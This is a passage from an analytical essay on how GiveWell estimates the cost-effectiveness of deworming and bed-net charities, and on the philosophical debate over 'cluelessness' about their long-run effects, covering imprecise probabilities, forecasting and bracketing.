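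More evidence might not help much. The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (2023) points to a second long-run study, from China. Simply averaging the two studies' results would raise deworming's cost-effectiveness by 22 per cent, but adding rough adjustments for context would lower it by 22 per cent.

Lewit-Mendes and colleagues have a more basic worry, that the dewormed children may have become only slightly more productive, but enough to win better jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people. Part of their gain would then have come at those people's expense. The trial couldn't detect this, because it compared treated children with untreated ones and didn't measure effects on the local economy as a whole. GiveWell lowered its estimate by 3 per cent to allow for this. The SoGive team's own calculation lowers it by about a third, though they say others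 could reasonably disagree with the details, which depend partly on intuition.

Both teams had a randomised trial with twenty years of follow-up, and their estimates still depend mostly on judgement. That supports Karnofsky's doubts about forecasts over a hundred years or more. It fits less well with his 2013 statement that this kind of analysis almost never changed GiveWell's priorities, because tens of millions of dollars went to deworming on the basis of a highly uncertain long-run effect. Deworming is not among the top-charity programmes on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness page, last updated in September 2026.

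### Effects adjusted for by judgement

For effects that it doesn't model, GiveWell's staff have used a scoring sheet. They guess how much each effect would change the total if they did model it, and then give it three scores from 0 to 3. The first is for evidence, with 3 for an effect that is obvious or has strong direct support, such as a trial in a similar setting. The second is for how easy the effect would be to model. The third is for consistency, and an effect scores high if GiveWell's other models already include it. Each point adds 10 per cent to the weight that the guess receives. Sanjay Joshi reproduced the full sheet in an entry to a contest that GiveWell ran for criticism of its work. These are some of its entries:

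| Effect | Guess | Evidence | Ease | Consistency | Weight | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets prevent stillbirths | +10% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 90% | +9% |
| Nets leave children with less immunity to malaria | −10% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 40% | −4% |
| Nets change fertility | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% | not specified |
| Deworming has long-run benefits other than income | +40% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% | +4% |
| Some children would get deworming pills anyway | −35% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 40% | −14% |
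| Deworming affects the wider economy | −10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% | −3% |

GiveWell's staff heavily discounted effects for which there was no evidence and which nobody knew how to model. They guessed, for example, that the long-run benefits of deworming would add 40 per cent to the programme's value, one of the largest guesses on the sheet, but counted only a tenth of that. They put no number on the effect of nets on fertility, so it was left out of the calculation.

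It makes sense to trust a guess less when there is little evidence for it. The other two scores are harder to defend as a guide to how much good a programme does, because being difficult to model doesn't make an effect smaller. Consistency matters for ranking programmes, since leaving an effect out of every model may not change their order much. But a donor who wants to know how much good her money does, or whether it does good at all, needs the effect to be counted.

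Guesses about unmeasured effects can be far off. When nets prevent malaria, families and governments spend less on treatment. GiveWell had guessed that these savings added 10 per cent to the value of nets, and counted them as 6 per cent. When it estimated them properly, the figure was 20 per cent (GiveWell, 2023).

By July 2024 GiveWell had replaced that version of the sheet. The latest itemised list for nets, in the December 2023 report, adds 38 per cent to the estimate for Uganda. Lower treatment costs add 20 percentage points, and less illness, less anaemia and fewer stillbirths each add 9. The largest deduction is 15 points, because extra nets tend to go to areas with less malaria. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* page gives the same total of 38 per cent for a 2025 grant for nets in Ondo State, Nigeria.

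GiveWell's range for the Uganda figure is 26 to 51 per cent, which would make nets between 14 and 17 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. That is narrow for effects nobody has measured, because the list covers the recipients' health and finances and the details of distributing nets, but not politics, animals or the size of later generations. If Greaves's first premise is right, most of the uncertainty comes from effects that aren't on the list.

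### Does starting from zero favour charities?

Multiplying a guess by a weight below 100 per cent moves it towards zero. For a benefit this is cautious, because a charity gets less credit when the evidence is poor. Joshi objects that it is not cautious for a harm, because the less GiveWell knows about a possible harm, the less that harm counts against the charity. The sheet has more than 60 entries, 18 of them negative. Joshi calculates that using the unweighted guesses would lower the estimate for New Incentives, a charity that pays parents in Nigeria to have their children vaccinated, by about 8 per cent.

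Joshi also modelled one of the harms more carefully. If children would have taken deworming pills anyway, a programme that supplies them achieves less than it seems to. GiveWell guessed a loss of 35 per cent, which it weighted down to 14 per cent. Joshi's model gave 11.7 per cent. He attributes the closeness of the last two figures to chance, since the two methods have little in common. One case can't prove much, but here GiveWell's unweighted guess was about three times Joshi's estimate, and the weighting brought it closer.

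Still, the objection is sound. GiveWell discounts benefits because it believes having a positive impact is very hard, so most impressive results are exaggerated. That is no reason to think guesses about harms are exaggerated too. A better starting point for estimating harms would be the typical size of similar harms, where anyone has measured them.

### Effects left out, and GiveWell's position now

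The report on nets also lists effects that the model ignores. GiveWell leaves out skin reactions to the insecticide because it thinks they are a very minor concern. Parents also have fewer children when more of them survive. Following Roodman, GiveWell expects this drop in births to offset only part of the lives saved where it funds nets. It leaves the drop out of its cost per life saved because whether fewer births make the programme less valuable depends on one's ethics. It adds that some of the people who helped set its values for saving lives may have taken the drop into account.

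Greaves uses this effect as her main example. GiveWell understandably leaves it out, since no study can show how a donor should value people who are never born. But leaving it out has the same result as valuing it at zero, and a donor who thinks a larger population is very good or very bad should disagree with that value.

Evaluators differ in which effects they count. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, says that GiveWell includes more secondary outcomes, such as the effect of health programmes on income, but discounts the evidence more heavily. In 2022, Coefficient Giving found that its own method rated the same grants 18 per cent more cost-effective than GiveWell's did. That gap is small by the standards of this debate, but the similar results are weak evidence that either method is accurate if both leave out the same long-run effects.

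GiveWell has been open about the gaps in its models. Its internal critique, *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities*, found that the models made only rough allowances for matters such as how a disease spreads, and that they had become too complex. The main model for nets ran to 225 lines, and the complexity had led to at least two errors. Adding effects to fix the first problem worsens the second, because each new effect makes a model longer. In December 2025, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* gave GiveWell a score out of ten for its progress on each of 14 such problems. The lowest score, a 4, was for factors that its models may miss. GiveWell had also made its estimates of long-run income more consistent. They now account for 20 to 30 per cent of the benefits of its top charities, compared with 10 to 40 per cent before.

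GiveWell says on its cost-effectiveness page that its estimates are the most important input into its grants, but it also calls them "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. New research can change the estimates substantially. For example, GiveWell now thinks that the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, is three to four times as cost-effective as it had believed.

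GiveWell says in its 2023 paper on uncertainty that neither discounting a model's inputs nor putting ranges around them helps if the model has the wrong structure. To address that problem, it considers factors outside the model, such as expert opinion and a programme's track record, although it had not yet worked out how much weight to give them. These checks can catch a mistake about how many nets people use. They help much less with the effects of a child's survival on later generations, because no programme has a track record there.

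## What should a donor do when the long-run balance is unknown?

In her 2020 talk, Greaves considered five responses to cluelessness. A donor could refine the model, give up on effective altruism, make bolder estimates, ignore what they can't estimate, or fund work aimed at the far future. Greaves quickly set aside refining the model, because a donor could learn almost nothing about later generations even from GiveWell's fuller analyses.

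Giving up is harder to dismiss. A donor who is no longer confident that her money does good may prefer to pay off her mortgage, and Greaves doesn't want anyone to shame her out of saying so. Greaves hopes giving up is the wrong response but doesn't argue that it is.

Cluelessness gives a donor no altruistic reason to keep her money. Paying off her mortgage instead would also have effects that last for centuries, and she can't tell whether those are good either. She may still have only her own interests to decide by, unless she has reasons to help that don't depend on adding up consequences, such as compassion for a sick child.

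### Is a best guess good enough?

Making bolder estimates means modeling everything until the end of time and guessing wherever the evidence runs out. Greaves says that if good decisions require such guesses, perhaps donors should make them, but she confesses to "profound discomfort" with doing so. A donor might guess that bed nets raise the population and that a larger population is good, then spend a fifth of her salary based on that guess, knowing she could just as easily have guessed the opposite. If a friend guessed the opposite and paid to shrink the population, they would undo each other's work when they could have agreed on something else to fund.

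Milan Griffes had raised a similar doubt in a series of Forum posts that began in 2017. The standard advice for an uncertain donor is to make her best guesses and choose the option with the highest expected value. Griffes objected that nobody can see how people arrive at such guesses. When asked where a probability came from, people often answer that it seems about right. One commenter replied that human reasoning is generally murky, so this isn't a particular fault of expected value. Another said that someone with several conflicting estimates should average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be correct. That is sound, but the donor then has to guess the weights.

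*Five Ways to Handle Flow-Through Effects*, another Forum post, suggests weighting each effect by one's confidence in it. In its made-up example, AMF has a short-term effect of +1, a medium-term effect of +10, and a long-term effect of +100 or −100, depending on whether economic development is good. A donor who is 60 per cent sure that it is good expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 from the long term. She is ten times as confident in the short-term figure as in the medium-term one, and twice as confident in the medium-term figure as in the long-term one. The total is

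1 + (1/10)(10) + (1/10)(1/2)(20) = 3.

The rule keeps very speculative effects from dominating the sum. But the donor has no evidence for being ten times as confident rather than twice or fifty times, and her figure of 60 per cent already reflects her doubts about development. The choice of weights can also decide whether she gives at all. Suppose she puts the chance that development is good at 40 per cent, and so expects −20 from the long term. AMF's total is then 1 with the weights and −9 without them.

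### What if the probabilities disagree?

Some philosophers would let a donor have imprecise credences, which means she holds a set of probability functions that are each a reasonable reading of the evidence, rather than a single one. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2019) considers what follows for a choice between AMF and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Under a decision rule called maximality, the donor should prefer AMF only if it has the higher expected value under every function in her set. Suppose AMF's expected value is higher by 50 under one function, higher by 20 under another and lower by 5 under a third. Then she prefers neither gift. She doesn't consider them equally good either. If she did, adding one net to the AMF gift would make her prefer it, but in this case she would still have no preference.

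Mogensen argues that the evidence on population, growth and politics is so ambiguous that a reasonable set of probability functions will include at least one on which Make-A-Wish is the better choice. He concedes that this rests largely on intuition. If he is right, many of the rankings proposed by effective altruists are in doubt.

Maximality still excludes some options. A Forum commenter imagined four gifts with expected values of −100 to 100, 5 to 50, 1 to 1,000, and 100 to 105. The fourth is at least as good as the first two on every estimate, so a donor can drop those, but she can't rank it against the third. Another commenter wasn't persuaded, because someone with money to donate has to do something with it and can't choose "I don't know".

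Gregory Lewis, replying on the Forum to both Greaves and Mogensen, thinks a donor should make a single best guess and keep in mind how shaky it is. He objects that under maximality one probability function can block any verdict, however many others favour AMF. People usually have some sense of which probabilities are more reasonable, and the rule makes no use of it. He also points out that evidence may never settle the question. Even if study after study found that AMF increases the population, a set that started out wide might still contain a function that puts the probability of this below a half, leaving the donor without an answer.

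Both objections are stronger against maximality than against the doubt behind it. A donor can agree that one eccentric probability function shouldn't be enough to override all the others and still not know what probabilities to assign.

Lewis also argues that people who write down numbers tend to do better than chance. In December 2017 he gave a 10 per cent chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019, though he knew very little about the politics of the 27 countries. None did, and his Brier score (a measure of squared forecast error, where lower is better) was 0.02. He averaged about 0.23 across all his forecasts, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions.

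Lewis and the median forecaster both did much better than chance, because always guessing 50 per cent would have scored 0.5 on the version of the Brier score used for their forecasts. A commenter objected that this strategy would score 0.25, barely worse than Lewis and better than the median forecaster, but that figure comes from a version that counts only the error on the event happening. Lewis's 10 per cent forecast would have scored 0.01 on that version. It scored 0.02, so his scores also include the error on the event not happening, which doubles them.

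It is less clear that forecasting skill over a year or so supports judgements about centuries. Lewis thinks the two differ only in degree, since both involve chains of uncertain inference and considerations the forecaster may have missed. But his 10 per cent came mostly from a sense of how often such things happen, and nobody has a comparable record for the effects of population growth over 500 years. Forecasters can also learn from their scores, but nobody has ever been scored on a forecast that long. The tournaments show that a quick guess on an unfamiliar subject can carry some information, but not how much it carries when the forecast spans a century. Lewis's argument requires only a little information, because he holds that a donor with nothing else to go on should act on even a slight lean.

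### Is it worth studying the long-run questions?

Lewis doesn't want donors to stop at a quick guess. Two people can hold the same probability but differ in how easily they would change it. In an example from the comments on Griffes's post, two people each put a 50 per cent chance on Pepsi's shares beating the market next month, but one knows nothing about the company and the other has studied it for a week. If an insider then praises the company, the first might move to 55 per cent and the second only to 51.

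Lewis advises spending time on important questions where more thought is likely to change our guesses. No amount of study will tell us which way to wave an arm to prevent a hurricane, so we can ignore such effects. But a week's thought about whether economic growth in poor countries is good in the long run would probably change a donor's estimate, and he thinks the answer matters far more than a better figure for deaths averted. Lewis believes that AMF does more good than Make-A-Wish, but he bases this much more on guesswork about the long run than on trials of bed nets.

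A critical commenter on his post asked who would act on the results. If a donor concludes that AMF's main benefit is faster growth, she should look for whatever speeds up growth the most, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if that were a charity chosen for preventing malaria. The commenter knew of nobody who thought that the far future mattered most, believed they could influence it, and focused on AMF.

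This is probably right about where a successful investigation would lead. But the research could also show that nets do harm in the long run, and a donor who gives to AMF for the children's sake would want to know that, even if she had no interest in funding growth. Another commenter similarly argued that the worry applies to donors to GiveWell's charities whether or not anyone can find a better way to influence the future.

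### Should a donor aim at the far future, or hedge?

Greaves herself favours funding work chosen for its long-run effects, such as projects that reduce the chance of human extinction or improve long-lasting political institutions. She thinks donors can do better with these projects than with bed nets, which nobody chose with the far future in mind. She holds this view tentatively, since nobody can run a trial on these projects either.

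In a comment on the talk, Michael St. Jules doubted that donors could tell good long-run projects from bad ones. He compared such projects to PlayPumps, roundabouts meant to pump water as children played on them, which turned out worse than the hand pumps they replaced. People discovered that failure because they could measure the results, but funders of a project meant to help people in a thousand years may never be able to do so. Another commenter suggested cleaner energy, better protective equipment against pandemics, and food stockpiles as reasonably safe bets. People can check within a lifetime whether these work, though that still wouldn't show how they affect the far future.

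St. Jules proposed hedging instead. A donor who worries about AMF's effect on population could also give to a family planning charity, so that the two effects offset each other. She would no longer have to decide whether a larger population is good, but she would still have to know how much the nets change it. On Roodman's estimates, she would need to prevent at least half a birth per life saved in a country such as Niger, but where couples already have two children or fewer, the same hedge would shrink the population. St. Jules admitted that he had no idea how to hedge AMF's economic effects.

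### The argument from unawareness

Greaves hoped that donors would be less clueless about projects aimed at the far future. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, denies it. He starts from what he calls unawareness. Many possible consequences of our acts have never occurred to us, and we understand others only in rough outline. His argument has three premises:

- To prefer one act to another on impartial altruistic grounds, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
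- If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting your idealised self to rank either act higher, or to rank them equal.
- Our understanding of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on those grounds.

Effective altruists may already rely on something like this idealised self. They often talk about "the" expected value of a project as if it were a fact about the world. In *Whose expected value?*, Jesse Clifton suggests that this makes sense if they mean the value that a vastly better reasoner with the same evidence would assign. Clifton thinks that people who tried to match that reasoner's views would end up much less sure of their own.

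In support of the third premise, DiGiovanni argues that effective altruists keep discovering considerations that reverse their view of a project, so they will probably find more. He says this problem doesn't undermine everyday decisions in the same way, because we understand the mechanisms much better and have a record of success, advantages we lack when we try to do good across the whole future.

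Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) calls it very natural to respond that if DiGiovanni is right, we have no reason to do anything, so we may as well assume he is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that we would still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion. He also thinks it matters which premise a donor rejects. A donor who sets aside the consequences she is clueless about should arguably favour near-term causes, while one who insists on making best guesses about everything should include as many far-fetched considerations as she can.

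In August 2026 the Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges awarded three prizes but withheld another, worth up to $50,000, because no entry had significantly changed their minds. The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, all of whom had defended some form of cluelessness, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument withstood the critiques.

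### Can a donor still prefer some gifts to others?

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which won first prize, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that they still rule out some acts. Suppose one gift does 100 units of good if a larger population is good and none otherwise. A second does 100 units if a larger population is bad and none otherwise, and a third does 40 units either way. A donor with no idea whether a larger population is good can't rank the third gift against either of the others. But if she tosses a coin to choose between the first two, she can expect 50 units whatever the probability that a larger population is good, so she is justified in preferring the coin toss to the third gift.

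Thornley recommends choosing acts that are uniquely best on at least one function, which the third gift never is. These acts are hard to identify. Thornley had proposed ruling out any act that a donor could never, on reflection, rank above both of its close neighbours. For example, a gift of $5.00 is unlikely to beat both $4.99 and $5.01. When a commenter pointed out that the three might tie, Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. Extreme acts, such as giving away all your money, are the easiest to identify. But another commenter suspected that doing nothing is also nearly always best on some function, in which case the rule permits a donor to give everything or nothing. Clifton mainly doubted the rule because an act can be best on one function and terrible on another, so being best on one is a weak reason to choose it.

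Vinding shared second prize for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. Like Lewis, he objects that maximality lets a single function prevent a verdict, and he proposes that one act can be better than another to a degree. One simple version compares the midpoints of the acts' ranges of expected value. If AMF's range runs from −20 to 100 and Make-A-Wish's from −50 to 50, the midpoints are 40 and 0, so AMF ranks higher.

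Clifton objected that midpoints can change places for no good reason. Vinding gave an example with four probability functions:

| | Expected values | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Background events | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

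A is ahead of B, but adding events that will happen whichever act the donor chooses puts B ahead. Vinding replied that this reversal might be defensible, that other graded rules might avoid it, and that maximality has worse implications. DiGiovanni also objected that the ends of the ranges are themselves hopelessly vague. That objection is more damaging for AMF, because a donor who can't say whether the best case would do more good than the worst case would do harm can't say whether the midpoint is above zero.

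Richard Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, rejects the argument more directly. Fallibilism is the view that we can reasonably believe things we might be wrong about. Chappell agrees that it is often extremely hard to know what would be best, but DiGiovanni's conclusion is much stronger, since it implies that nobody could reasonably think starting a nuclear war is worse than not starting one. Chappell is more confident that this is false than that all three premises are true. A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who thinks a nuclear war would be good because the survivors would be more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over his. Chappell answered that the same question applies to any philosophical dispute, and that people have to judge the claims for themselves.

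Nuclear war is a good counterexample to the claim that no act is better than any other, but it doesn't help much with bed nets, where the considerations are far more evenly divided. For cases like that, Chappell proposes that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects. This is close to Karnofsky's optimism of 2013, and the chance would only have to be slightly above half. Suppose again that saving a child gains 60 life-years directly and that the long-run effect is 6,000 life-years, for better or worse. If the chance that it is for the better is 51 per cent, the expected long-run effect is +120 life-years. But a donor can't easily tell by common sense whether the chance is 51 or 49 per cent, and at 49 per cent the expected long-run effect is −120 life-years, which outweighs the 60 gained directly.

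Chappell also draws on the philosopher Caspar Hare to attack the first premise. Suppose you can't rank a holiday in the Alps against one at the beach, and adding $20 to either wouldn't settle it. The tickets for the two holidays are in separate closed bags, one of which also contains $20. You should take the bag with the money, though you know you would have no preference if you could see inside. So you can reasonably prefer something that a better-informed version of you would not. For a donor, the $20 corresponds to the life she knows she can save. The comparison works well for simple cluelessness, since either ticket is equally likely to be in either bag. But a donor considering bed nets has evidence about their long-run effects and can't work out what it implies.

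### Can she ignore what she can't estimate?

A donor can ignore the effects she can't estimate and act on the best model available, as most people who follow GiveWell do. Greaves compares this to searching under a lamp-post because that is where the light is. She finds it tempting but doesn't think it is right, since the ignored effects matter just as much.

A newer proposal, called bracketing, gives a reason for leaving them out. In an essay that shared second prize with Vinding's, the pseudonymous Impartial Partially argues that our reasons to do good come from individual people, not from a grand total. As Aldred and Tremlett explain in their report of the judging, a donor should therefore consider each person separately and count only those for whom she can tell which act is better. A child at risk of malaria is clearly better off with a net. If the donor has no idea how the net will affect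 anyone born in 2500, those people give her no reason either way, so she should decide based on the child's interest.

This explains, better than the lamp-post does, why a donor might help the child in front of her while admitting she doesn't know the total effect. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards this form of bracketing. But he doubted bracketing would settle the choice in practice, because AMF seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. The donor can't leave those people out, and she doesn't know how their gains and losses balance.
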